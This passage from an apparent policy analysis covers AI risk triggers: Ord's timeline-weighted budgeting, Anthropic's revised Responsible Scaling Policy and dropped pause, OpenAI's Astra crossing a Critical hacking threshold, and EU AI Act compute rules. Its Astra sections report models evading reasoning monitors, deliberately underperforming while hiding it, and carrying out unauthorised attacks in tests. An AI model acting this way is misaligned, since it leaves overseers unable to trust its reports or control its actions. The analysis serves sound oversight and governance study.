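Ord recommends spreading effort across the distribution of possible dates, with somewhat more on short timelines than their probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for those. In Ord's view, governments and universities put too little extra effort into short timelines, while people who already work on AI risk may put in too much and neglect projects that need five years or more to produce results. Ord also warns officials not to use the uncertainty as a reason to believe whichever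 date they like, or to wait until the date is clear. It probably won't be clear until the events have begun, when only the crudest responses will be possible.

Spreading effort makes sense only if each policy has diminishing returns. If half the money always bought half the benefit, the government should put everything into the policy with the highest expected value. Suppose instead that a policy with a quarter of the budget achieves half its score (in general, the square root of its share), and that the benefits of different policies add up. Then the best division of the budget depends on the forecast as follows:

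| Forecast | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's (10%, 35%, 55%) | 7% | 41% | 51% |
| Kokotajlo's, early 2026 (28%, 48%, 24%) | 21% | 46% | 32% |

A government that has to pick one policy switches from C to B when it replaces Ord's forecast with Kokotajlo's, but a government that divides its budget among the policies only adjusts the shares. Dividing the budget also reduces the loss from using the wrong forecast. If Kokotajlo's forecast is the better one, a government that divided its budget according to Ord's loses about 3% of the expected benefit it could have had, while one that put everything into C instead of B loses 17%.

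Money and the careers of a few thousand researchers are easy to divide, but laws are harder. A legislature can't pass part of a trigger, and a company either has to stop training a model or it doesn't. For decisions like these, even a broad forecast leads to a single choice, which may turn out badly under other forecasts that the evidence doesn't exclude. Mogensen and Thorstad describe this as the main worry behind robust methods.

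Ord's approach lets people see what they are disagreeing about. Anyone who thinks 10% is too low for the short timeline can say so and recalculate the result. If an official instead leaves that timeline off the list, that amounts to giving it a probability of zero, and the minister who signs the policy may never find out.

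## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the end of its pause commitment

In the worked example, the trigger-based policy did badly on the short timeline because models reached the trigger before officials had finished preparing. Anthropic ran into a similar problem with its September 2023 promise not to train or release dangerous models until it had adequate safeguards. The company dropped the promise in February 2026, when its leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next triggers within two years.

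### The parts of an if-then commitment

Holden Karnofsky explained the idea behind such promises in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have safeguards Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delay the model if they are not. Karnofsky's main example is a model that could advise an amateur on making a chemical or biological weapon.

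He calls the dangerous capability a tripwire. In this case, it is the ability to give a malicious person advice good enough for a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Once a model can do that, the developer may release it only in ways that would reliably keep a determined person from getting such advice, and must store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them. A developer that can't meet these conditions shouldn't release or even keep the model, so in practice it probably has to stop development when warning signs appear.

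Testing whether a model has the capability is hard. In the ideal experiment, people with no special expertise would try to make and release a weapon, some with the model's help and some without, but nobody can run that. Researchers can instead have participants work with a harmless microbe that is similarly difficult to handle, but this is slow and expensive. They can also ask human experts to play the part of the AI, and later check whether a model answers the same questions as well. Most developers used much cheaper tests, such as written questions about chemistry and biology. A model that does badly on these would be a poor adviser on weapons, but so might one that does well, because answering questions is easier than guiding someone through a laboratory project.

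Because the tests are easier than the real task, a developer can leave a safety margin, or "buffer", by acting when the results suggest that a model is nearing the tripwire.

Karnofsky thought people who disagreed about timelines could agree on the commitment. Someone who expects the capability next year would support it because it should bring in safeguards soon. Someone who thinks the capability may never arrive could support it too, because it would require little more than testing.

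But the Carnegie Endowment paper also describes companies predicting that they have "N years" before models reach the tripwire, and staffing their safety teams accordingly. If the safeguards take T years to build and the capability arrives in A years, a company that starts now has to pause for T − A years, or not at all if A is larger than T. If the safeguards take four years, for example, the company has to pause for two years if the capability arrives in two, but not at all if it arrives in ten. People with different timelines can therefore sign the same commitment while expecting it to require pauses of very different lengths.

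### From the first version to level 3

Anthropic was the first company to publish a policy of this kind. It borrowed the structure from the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each AI Safety Level, or ASL, was a set of safeguards, and more capable models needed higher levels. The company described levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above mostly undefined, because it didn't yet know what those models would be like. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published broadly similar frameworks within months. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, eleven other companies had one by early 2026.

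The first version included a sixfold safety margin in effective compute (training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms), meant to catch a dangerous ability while models were still well short of it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example in which effective compute grows ninefold in a year. At that rate, a developer would use up the sixfold margin in just under ten months. Anthropic tested its models every three months, so up to three of those months could pass before a test detected the change. If progress were twice as fast, the margin would last less than five months.

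Anthropic activated level 3 20 months after publishing the policy. The preparation may have required less time, but a company that waited until its tests reached a ten-month margin could easily have been late. Anthropic instead relied on a forecast and expanded its security and other safety teams well before any model needed level 3.

Anthropic also had no reliable way to measure the margin. In October 2024 it admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold gap, and that its methods couldn't predict such gaps with confidence. Version 2.0 of the policy, released that month, replaced the fixed margin with informal estimates of how further training and research would change a model's abilities. It also replaced fixed tests with a requirement to argue that each model was far enough from the thresholds.

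In May 2025 Anthropic activated level 3 for the first time, because it could no longer make a good enough case that its newest model posed little risk of helping amateurs make weapons. Earlier that month it had narrowed the level's security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. The company argued that a widely shared jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to break its rules, was a more likely route to a weapon than a stolen model. That argument is plausible, but changing a standard days before it applies still looks bad.

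Anthropic's main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the policy, thinks the company would not have achieved the same resistance to jailbreaks without the policy. The work involved many departments with other priorities, and the policy gave everyone a public goal that management supported. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) still wasn't sure the result was worth the effort.

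There are reasons to doubt how well the safeguards worked. A critic who replied to Karnofsky estimated that someone could jailbreak basically any model with about ten hours of effort, a small fraction of the time needed to build a weapon, but admitted spending only about five hours on the question. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). A company can meet the "then" part of a commitment on paper while its safeguards leave a lot of use uncovered.

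### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

By early 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests that its staff could run quickly. The company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic (2026) calls this the "zone of ambiguity". The company supported a large trial of people doing practical laboratory work, but the results were also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are out before they finish. If biological skill improved as fast as METR's measure of software tasks, which doubles every 4.3 months, a nine-month study would end with results for a model about a quarter as capable as the newest one.

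Anthropic had the same trouble with its thresholds for AI research, one of which was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. In February 2026 the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but acknowledged that the judgement was becoming harder and more subjective. The available tests were too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied largely on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the catastrophic risk from automated R&D was very low.

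The next set of thresholds was much more demanding. Anthropic had never fully defined levels 4 and 5, but people generally understood them to require protecting model weights from state-backed attackers, and perhaps making models resistant to those attackers' jailbreaks. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do this within two years except by pausing AI development, potentially for years, or by prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar. Employees preparing for level 4 could either try long shots that would probably waste their time, or improve security gradually and hope the thresholds were further away than they looked.

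Declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds would have meant a pause that could do Anthropic enormous damage. Karnofsky felt great pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions, but he disliked the incentive. The inconclusive tests made it worse. A company has to ignore or hide a clear result to avoid its consequences, but people can sincerely reach the convenient conclusion when the evidence is ambiguous.

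A pause might still have been worthwhile if it had persuaded others to stop, but Karnofsky thought it more likely that Anthropic would look alarmist, since it couldn't show that the danger was high, and that some rivals would see an opportunity. An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). Anthropic had hoped that by the time models reached the higher thresholds, governments would recognise the danger and help with safeguards that no company could build alone. But American politics had moved towards competitiveness and growth instead.

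### What replaced it

Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company will at least maintain its level 3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. It now lists security against state-backed thieves as a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic also promises to publish a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of goals it describes as ambitious but achievable, and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

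The goals have calendar dates, so Anthropic has partly replaced a capability-based rule with a date-based one. For example, it planned to develop an internal method of finding jailbreaks by 1 January 2027 that would do at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished on 6 October 2026. Karnofsky compares such goals to trying for a personal best in a race, which makes most people run faster than trying for a world record does.

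Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and release until it can strongly argue that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such models can contain the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards are as good. Neither promise covers a close race against careless competitors, the situation that made Anthropic give up its general commitment. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations, but it doesn't promise to.

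Anthropic made four smaller revisions by July, two of which changed the threshold for automated AI research. Version 3.0 had set the threshold at AI able to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers, and in April Anthropic specified the rate of progress. In July it added that AI would not meet the threshold by merely making up for a slowdown that had other causes. The July revision, version 3.4, was still Anthropic's policy on 2 December.

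Even the revised threshold was hard to apply. In August Anthropic reported that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR, which had seen the unredacted report, calculated that the company's own figures implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. METR's separate estimate of the company's speed was also very uncertain, so a more precise calculation would not have settled the matter.

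On 10 November Anthropic announced in a filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. It based the decision on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that it did so because benchmark results show an acceleration only after the research behind it has happened. A day earlier, the company had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself. Using a forecast gives Anthropic more time to respond, but outsiders can't check the forecast. Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, and it had redacted METR's material on how they might perform.

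Anthropic declared the threshold met less than nine months after version 3.0 removed the pause. The old policy would have required the company to halt or slow down when a model crossed a very similar threshold, unless it had protections that it didn't know how to build. Under the new policy, Anthropic plans to record all its important AI development work and have AI search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans more research on security and alignment, and outside review of its risk reports. The improved method of finding jailbreaks is part of the same plan. Anthropic finished it five weeks before declaring the threshold met, but the target date was seven weeks after the declaration.

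Karnofsky had predicted that Anthropic would find it easier to be honest about its models if an unwelcome conclusion didn't require a pause. The November announcement is some evidence for this, though a company selling shares also has legal reasons to disclose its risks.

### Whether a revisable promise is a commitment

Critics objected that Anthropic had never made a real commitment if it could change the conditions whenever it liked. A promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, and the company's leaders would then decide whether to keep the policy. One critic reported that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast, like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens. The same critic had argued for years that security against state-backed hackers was unachievable and that Anthropic would weaken the requirement before it applied,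 but employees dismissed this.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that other people had made important decisions because they believed the promise. Some critics added that Anthropic's leaders had a financial interest in the company's growth, which is a good reason not to let them alone decide when to slow it.

Karnofsky replied that he had never expected these policies to produce a long voluntary pause. He had hoped they would push companies to build safeguards quickly, give regulators tested practices to copy, and help people agree about the risks. He had always considered the original policy a first version. Commitments about a fast-changing technology can also end up harming safety, for instance by making staff protect model weights when they should be fixing more ordinary weaknesses. He thinks people should judge each revision on its merits,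 without assuming that loosening a promise is wrong.

He also denied that Anthropic could change the policy at any time. He had started pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, and it took a year of hard work. So the old promise did make the policy somewhat harder to change. But it failed when it would have mattered most, because Anthropic dropped it less than nine months before declaring a threshold that could have triggered a pause.

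The old policy also had an escape clause in a footnote. In 2023 this covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for an imminent global catastrophe. The second version broadened it to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor had crossed, or was about to cross, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. METR advised early on that a company using such a clause should tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

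Some people wanted Anthropic to wait and use the clause openly, hoping this would alarm governments into acting. Karnofsky expected that hardly anyone would be alarmed, because the evidence would still be ambiguous, and that other companies would learn they could scrap such promises once they became inconvenient. But they could have learned much the same from the rewrite, which didn't require Anthropic to tell anyone that its work was unsafe.

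Williams and Freund point out that the clause always made the old commitments conditional on what competitors did, but that the new policy reverses the default. Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards and could relax them if others were careless. It now starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if others are careful or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when nobody can tell how careful competitors are, which is probably most of the time, because Anthropic's default in that case used to be to stop and is now to continue.

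Williams and Freund disliked the update at first, particularly the loss of the pause commitment, but became more positive. They thought Anthropic was unlikely to have paused anyway, and that admitting this was better than keeping a promise it wouldn't honor. They welcomed the risk reports because they include models that the company uses only internally. But Anthropic sets its own goals and mostly assesses its own progress, and they worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency. They would have liked more commitments that don't depend on what competitors do, such as minimum spending on the safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability.

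### Promises made in hindsight

Another proposal is meant to stop developers from moving a threshold as they approach it. Under a "retroactive" if-then commitment, developers would do what they would have promised in 2020 if someone had described today's models to them. A sensible person in 2020 might have wanted to pause if an AI system appeared to deceive people or pretended to share its developers' goals. Models have since done things like this. Under the proposal, companies would therefore pause until safety researchers agree on the necessary safeguards and the companies have put them in place. Near misses would also count, because the purpose is to stop when a system looks potentially dangerous, without waiting for proof.

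The method is attractive because people tend to get used to each new ability, and those writing rules in 2020 would have had less money at stake. It also doesn't require forecasting when a capability will arrive, since it is already here. But nobody wrote these promises in 2020, and someone making them up now knows which conditions models have met, so an advocate of a pause can easily list those and an opponent can think of others that models haven't met.

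People in 2020 could also have been wrong about what was dangerous. Anthropic's first policy required stricter safeguards for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. In 2024 the company decided that this level of ability didn't justify level 3 safeguards, and made it a reason for further testing instead. Either the company had learned something or it had become used to the danger, and a retroactive commitment would hold it to its earlier judgement regardless. Such a commitment would be more useful as a check that required a company to explain publicly what new evidence had changed its mind.

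### Timing, measurement and competition

The pause commitment became a problem because powerful models were arriving before the safeguards were ready. If the next thresholds had been ten years away, Anthropic might have built the safeguards first. It would then not have needed to pause, and its competitors' behaviour would have mattered much less.

But competition, not a short timeline, was the main reason Anthropic refused to pause. If every leading developer had faced the same requirement, stopping for two years would have been expensive but wouldn't have let a less careful company take the lead. Anthropic still recommends strict safeguards for the whole industry, which suggests that it objects mainly to adopting them alone. This explanation is also the most convenient one for a company that wants to keep growing, and outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic would have sacrificed under a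 common rule.

The measurement problem seems to have mattered less than the other two, though it made both worse. The evidence was also ambiguous in May 2025, and Anthropic adopted level 3 anyway because the burden was manageable. Clearer tests in 2026 would not have made the higher levels quicker to build. They might have helped Anthropic convince governments that everyone needed to stop, and they would have made it harder for the company to delay admitting it had reached a threshold.

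The original policy therefore depended on safeguards being ready before the capabilities, or on governments stepping in by then. In 2023, Karnofsky already doubted that companies could protect model weights from states if transformative AI came very soon. He supported the requirement anyway, expecting companies to start working towards it and "figure something out" if time ran short and no regulation had arrived. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He was still seeking the government help that the company had hoped to have by then.

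## OpenAI's Astra model: a capability threshold that was crossed

Six months after Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, OpenAI had to act on a similar one. In August 2026 its staff found that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the highest level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy. OpenAI paused some of its work and tightened security, then released the model about four weeks after the finding.

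### What the policy requires

OpenAI first published its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023. Under the second version (2025), the company tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, called High and Critical.

In cybersecurity, a model reaches the High level if it removes an existing bottleneck to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the search for useful flaws in software. A model reaches the Critical level if it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and develop working exploits for them. It also reaches that level if, given only a general goal, it can devise a new kind of attack on a well-defended target and carry it out from start to finish without human help.

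| Level | During development | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| High | Meet the High security standard, and guard against misaligned behaviour before using the model widely inside the company | Have safeguards against misuse that meet the High standard |
| Critical | Halt until the company has specified safeguards and security standards for this level, and keep the risk of severe harm sufficiently low | Have safeguards that keep the risk of severe harm from the release sufficiently low |

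The Critical duties apply even if OpenAI never plans to release the model. A model this good at hacking could do serious damage from inside the company if a malicious employee misused it or if it acted on its own.

Some of this wording is loose. Writing down a standard may take a day, while building systems that meet it takes much longer. The duty to keep risk low applies in the meantime, but OpenAI decides what is "sufficiently" low. A group of its safety leaders makes a recommendation, senior management accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, from ailabwatch, objects that the framework mostly doesn't state how confident the company must be in its safeguards, and so "isn't much of a commitment".

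The framework also has an escape clause, as Anthropic's policy did. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more careful than the other developer. OpenAI did not invoke this clause when it announced its decisions about Astra.

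### The warning and the pauses

During testing in July 2026, OpenAI models compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Astra was not involved, but because of the incident, OpenAI was already restricting some of its research when the Astra results arrived.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It had reached this conclusion only the night before, based on expert assessments and tests from "the past few days". It paused only the internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet its new security requirements. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including during training. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily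 (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

OpenAI gave a fuller account on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, it had paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while staff used smaller runs to check how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. Many other Astra jobs were waiting for OpenAI to move them to more secure systems.

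OpenAI had also expanded its monitoring, which until then had not covered every training run in which models used tools. When the new system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered.

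### The rating and the release

On 28 August, three weeks after the warning, OpenAI resumed the large training run for future versions of Astra, once its new safety and security requirements were in place. It disclosed this on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), which also confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. The framework allows the company to resume training before announcing the rating if the safeguards are adequate, but outsiders had no chance to examine the final rating before the run resumed.

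OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) presents the evidence for the rating. The company's experts gave Astra a goal and supervised it without offering any ideas. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and combined them to run its own commands on the computer. This took 29 hours against a version that turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and another 12 hours against the official release. Astra also found a way to take full control of a well-defended operating system within 12 hours.

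Outside testers found a large improvement but gave less decisive evidence that Astra had crossed the threshold. Irregular, a security company, tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 38% of them, compared with 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Its paper *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that neither model solved any of the challenges in the hardest category.

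OpenAI's definition refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", so the company could have argued that Astra fell short. It chose the stricter label, which shows that companies don't always interpret ambiguous evidence in the way that suits them, as Karnofsky had feared they would. But the stricter label was easier to accept here, because by then OpenAI thought it had the safeguards it needed.

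OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, with its strongest hacking abilities restricted. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced cybersecurity work. In one of the company's tests, the standard version completed 2.4% of requests to write a demonstration exploit, while the version for vetted security professionals completed 92%.

OpenAI acknowledged a weakness in these safeguards in its *Safety overview* (2026). Its monitors rely partly on the reasoning a model writes as it works, and Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what that reasoning reveals. When Britain's AI Security Institute told Astra to follow a rule about its written reasoning, the model complied in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that models like Astra could evade its reasoning monitors under adversarial conditions, although so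 far it had mostly seen this when testers told the model to try.

OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. In one test of whether models would attack surrounding infrastructure instead of doing their assigned task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of runs and Astra in none. But on 28 September the AI Security Institute reported that, in its simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks through software that other systems depend on, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both results can be true, since a model may behave well in one setting and badly in another, but OpenAI's tests alone would have given too favourable a picture.

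The AI Security Institute provided much stronger evidence for the cybersecurity rating in December. It had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with good security and no deliberately planted way in. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into the network without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

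The network had no security team watching it, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The institute also switched off the models' safeguards. The result is therefore good evidence about the danger if someone stole Astra or got around its protections, which is what the Critical rating is supposed to capture, but it doesn't show what an ordinary user could do with the model.

### How much the commitment changed

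Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the pause as the first time OpenAI had stopped any part of AI development because of safety concerns. The threshold does not account for all of OpenAI's response, since the company later explained that the two-week halt in training followed the July incident. It had told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to that incident alone. The threshold and the incident overlapped in time and called for similar measures, so nobody outside OpenAI can fully separate their effects.

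The clearest effects of the threshold are the pause on Astra work that did not meet the new requirements and the extra monitoring of Astra. OpenAI might have taken the same steps without a written policy after such an alarming month, but the policy gave staff a level to test for and a stated consequence, and publicly ignoring both would have been embarrassing.

The sacrifice was also fairly small. OpenAI said the new security work caused great cost and delay, but it restarted its largest run within three weeks. Anthropic had expected its next set of safeguards to require a pause of several years. A company that accepts a three-week delay to keep a promise might not accept a three-year one, especially while its competitors continue.

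OpenAI also had considerable control over how long the pause would last. In April 2025 it had not yet specified what safeguards the Critical level would need, and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August 2026, 11 days after the warning about Astra, it was still planning a revision. A company that sets its safeguard requirements after seeing its model can choose ones it knows it can meet soon. There is no evidence that OpenAI chose weak requirements to shorten the pause, but a standard written in 2025 would have made that suspicion easier to dismiss.

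### Why the warning came so late

The framework contains no dates, but it depends on forecasts. OpenAI routinely tests a model before releasing it. It tests earlier, during development, if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. If those forecasts underestimate the risk, a dangerous model may spend months inside the company before anyone runs the tests that would trigger the Critical duties.

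OpenAI had an earlier signal in February 2026, about six months before the warning about Astra, when it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. It could have used the High level as a trigger to build Critical safeguards. The framework has a similar rule for AI self-improvement, which requires OpenAI to have made significant progress on its preparations for Critical by the time a model reaches High. The cybersecurity duties at the High level include no such preparation, only a general promise to start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold.

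If the safeguards take only a month to build, the trigger wouldn't need to be much lower than the dangerous level. With METR's 4.3-month doubling time, an ability grows by about 17% in a month, so a trigger at 85% of the dangerous level would give enough time. This assumes that ability rises smoothly and that someone is always measuring it. In practice, tests compare successive models, which can differ enormously. In an internal OpenAI test, models try to break through software similar to what the company uses to contain them. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on one of 22 targets and Astra on ten. Astra would probably have crossed a trigger set just below the dangerous level at the same time as it crossed the Critical threshold.

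The tests also have to reveal what a model can do. OpenAI told Astra to deliberately do badly on questions about dangerous subjects and to hide this. A monitor that read its reasoning detected less than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI admitted that it probably couldn't reliably catch the model doing this on its own. Nothing suggests that Astra did so in the cybersecurity tests, where it scored high enough to cause problems for OpenAI. But a capability-based rule would fail if a future model hid the ability meant to trigger it.

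The Critical threshold for self-improvement could give an even later warning. One of its two signs is that AI produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. If "several" means four, OpenAI would make 20 months' worth of progress at the 2024 rate before this sign was complete. The other sign, an AI research scientist better than any human, should appear earlier but is harder to define. Astra was rated below even the High level for self-improvement, so OpenAI still has some time to prepare. It has started preparing for the Critical level in biology too. It has brought in 25 outside scientists and biosecurity leaders to discuss which dangers to test for, and is drawing up a list of possible safeguards.

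### Nobody else had to respond

OpenAI's framework could slow only OpenAI. Axios reported on 19 August that Anthropic considered its own guardrails good enough to prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. Anthropic may have been right. But if other leading models would soon have Astra's abilities, their developers had reason to run similar tests quickly, and no agreement required them to. At the end of November, OpenAI's leaders proposed industry-wide limits.

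Five months before the Astra warning, Isaak Mengesha of the University of Amsterdam described this gap in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026). Mengesha argues that companies have fairly clear triggers for their own decisions but don't know what anyone else will do when one is met. Their policies also treat each danger separately, and none has a plan for, say, a cyberattack that disables a biology laboratory's safety systems. In a crisis, companies and governments would be discussing their responses for the first time.

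This uncertainty can discourage people from preparing at all. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to pool enough money to avoid a shared catastrophe. When players didn't know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even among those who wanted it to succeed. Each expected the others to hold back, so contributing looked like a waste.

Mengesha proposes a "Scenario Response Registry" run by a public authority. An independent panel would write a set of scenarios. AI developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would then file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans, point out gaps and conflicts, and hold regular exercises. It could reward good plans with lighter regulation or access to public computing power, and companies could post bonds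 they would lose if they failed to act as promised.

Such a registry might have included a scenario in which a developer announces that it can't rule out Critical hacking ability. Anthropic and Google could have stated beforehand how soon they would test their own models, and electricity companies could have stated how fast they could install emergency fixes. Nobody has to agree on when the announcement will come, but the panel does have to guess which dangers are likely enough to plan for, and Mengesha accepts that it might choose badly. Companies might also file impressive plans that they can't carry out or don't intend to.

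A harder problem is that a company might use a competitor's plan against it. If a developer knows its rival will stop training for a month after a certain test result, it can prepare to use that month to catch up. Mengesha would restrict who can read the plans, but the companies that need to coordinate are also competitors. The bonds might help by making it costly to break a joint promise to slow down, though companies would first have to agree to one.

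Mengesha doesn't expect a global system soon and would begin with whoever is willing, perhaps in one country or among a few companies. Mengesha prefers an imperfect registry now to a perfect one later because the participants need practice. The smallest useful version would need only some scenarios, a few willing participants, a body to review their plans, and regular exercises. It could probably start within months, which matters if the next warning comes as suddenly as the one about Astra.

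## The EU AI Act: a compute number, a capability test and a movable start date

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their own triggers and could rewrite them. Lawmakers have less freedom, because a law is slower to change and the companies it binds can challenge it in court. The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, has all three kinds of trigger. Its duties for the most advanced models depend on a capability test, with training compute as a proxy. Its duties for AI in sensitive uses, such as hiring or medical devices, begin on calendar dates. In July 2026, the EU postponed these duties less than two weeks before they were due to begin.

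### What legal certainty asks of a trigger

EU courts treat legal certainty, the ability to tell in advance what a rule requires, as a general principle of law. They accept broadly worded rules that contain no number and expect companies to take legal advice about them, but a company that could not have foreseen a duty has good grounds for contesting a fine.

For an AI trigger, this suggests four practical tests:

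- Can a company tell in advance that the rule will cover it?
- Can an outsider check whether the rule covers it?
- Can a company stay outside the rule without making its AI any safer?
- Can officials lawfully update the trigger as the technology changes?

Clarity alone isn't enough. Britain's old window tax was perfectly clear, and people bricked up their windows.

### How the Act picks out a model

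The Act's strictest duties for model developers apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Developers of these models must assess and reduce these risks and report serious incidents.

The legal test for the category is whether a model has "high impact capabilities", judged with suitable tools such as benchmarks (AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the official online text). The preamble defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models (AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*). This standard rises whenever the leading models improve, whereas OpenAI's Critical threshold describes particular things a model can do, regardless of how capable other models are.

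A company can't easily apply that test to a model it hasn't trained yet, so the Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The total includes operations used for everything the developer does to improve the model before release, such as generating synthetic training data and fine-tuning.

Developers can do most of the sums beforehand. Training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for every token (a word or part of one) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore needs:

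6 × 10¹¹ × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations

Training compute of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP is just under the 10²⁵ limit. If the developer uses another 1.5 × 10²⁴ on artificial data and fine-tuning, the total is 1.05 × 10²⁵ and the presumption applies.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 52* sets out what happens next:

1. The developer notifies the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of the model meeting the test, or of learning that it will. This can fall before training ends, as the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out in its summary of the Commission's guidelines.
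2. The developer may argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. It has to prove this; the Commission doesn't have to prove the opposite.
3. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, it rejects them and the model stays in the category.

The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. The criteria, listed in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, include the number of parameters, the training data and the estimated cost or energy use of training. Recital 111 adds the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. A developer with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

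The designation power lets the Commission respond to a dangerous model below the 10²⁵ compute threshold, but small developers can't predict when the Commission will use it. This leaves them less sure of their obligations than companies above the threshold. *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations*, by the law firm Paul Weiss, notes that the guidelines give no exhaustive method for judging systemic risk.

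### Who is covered, and who can check

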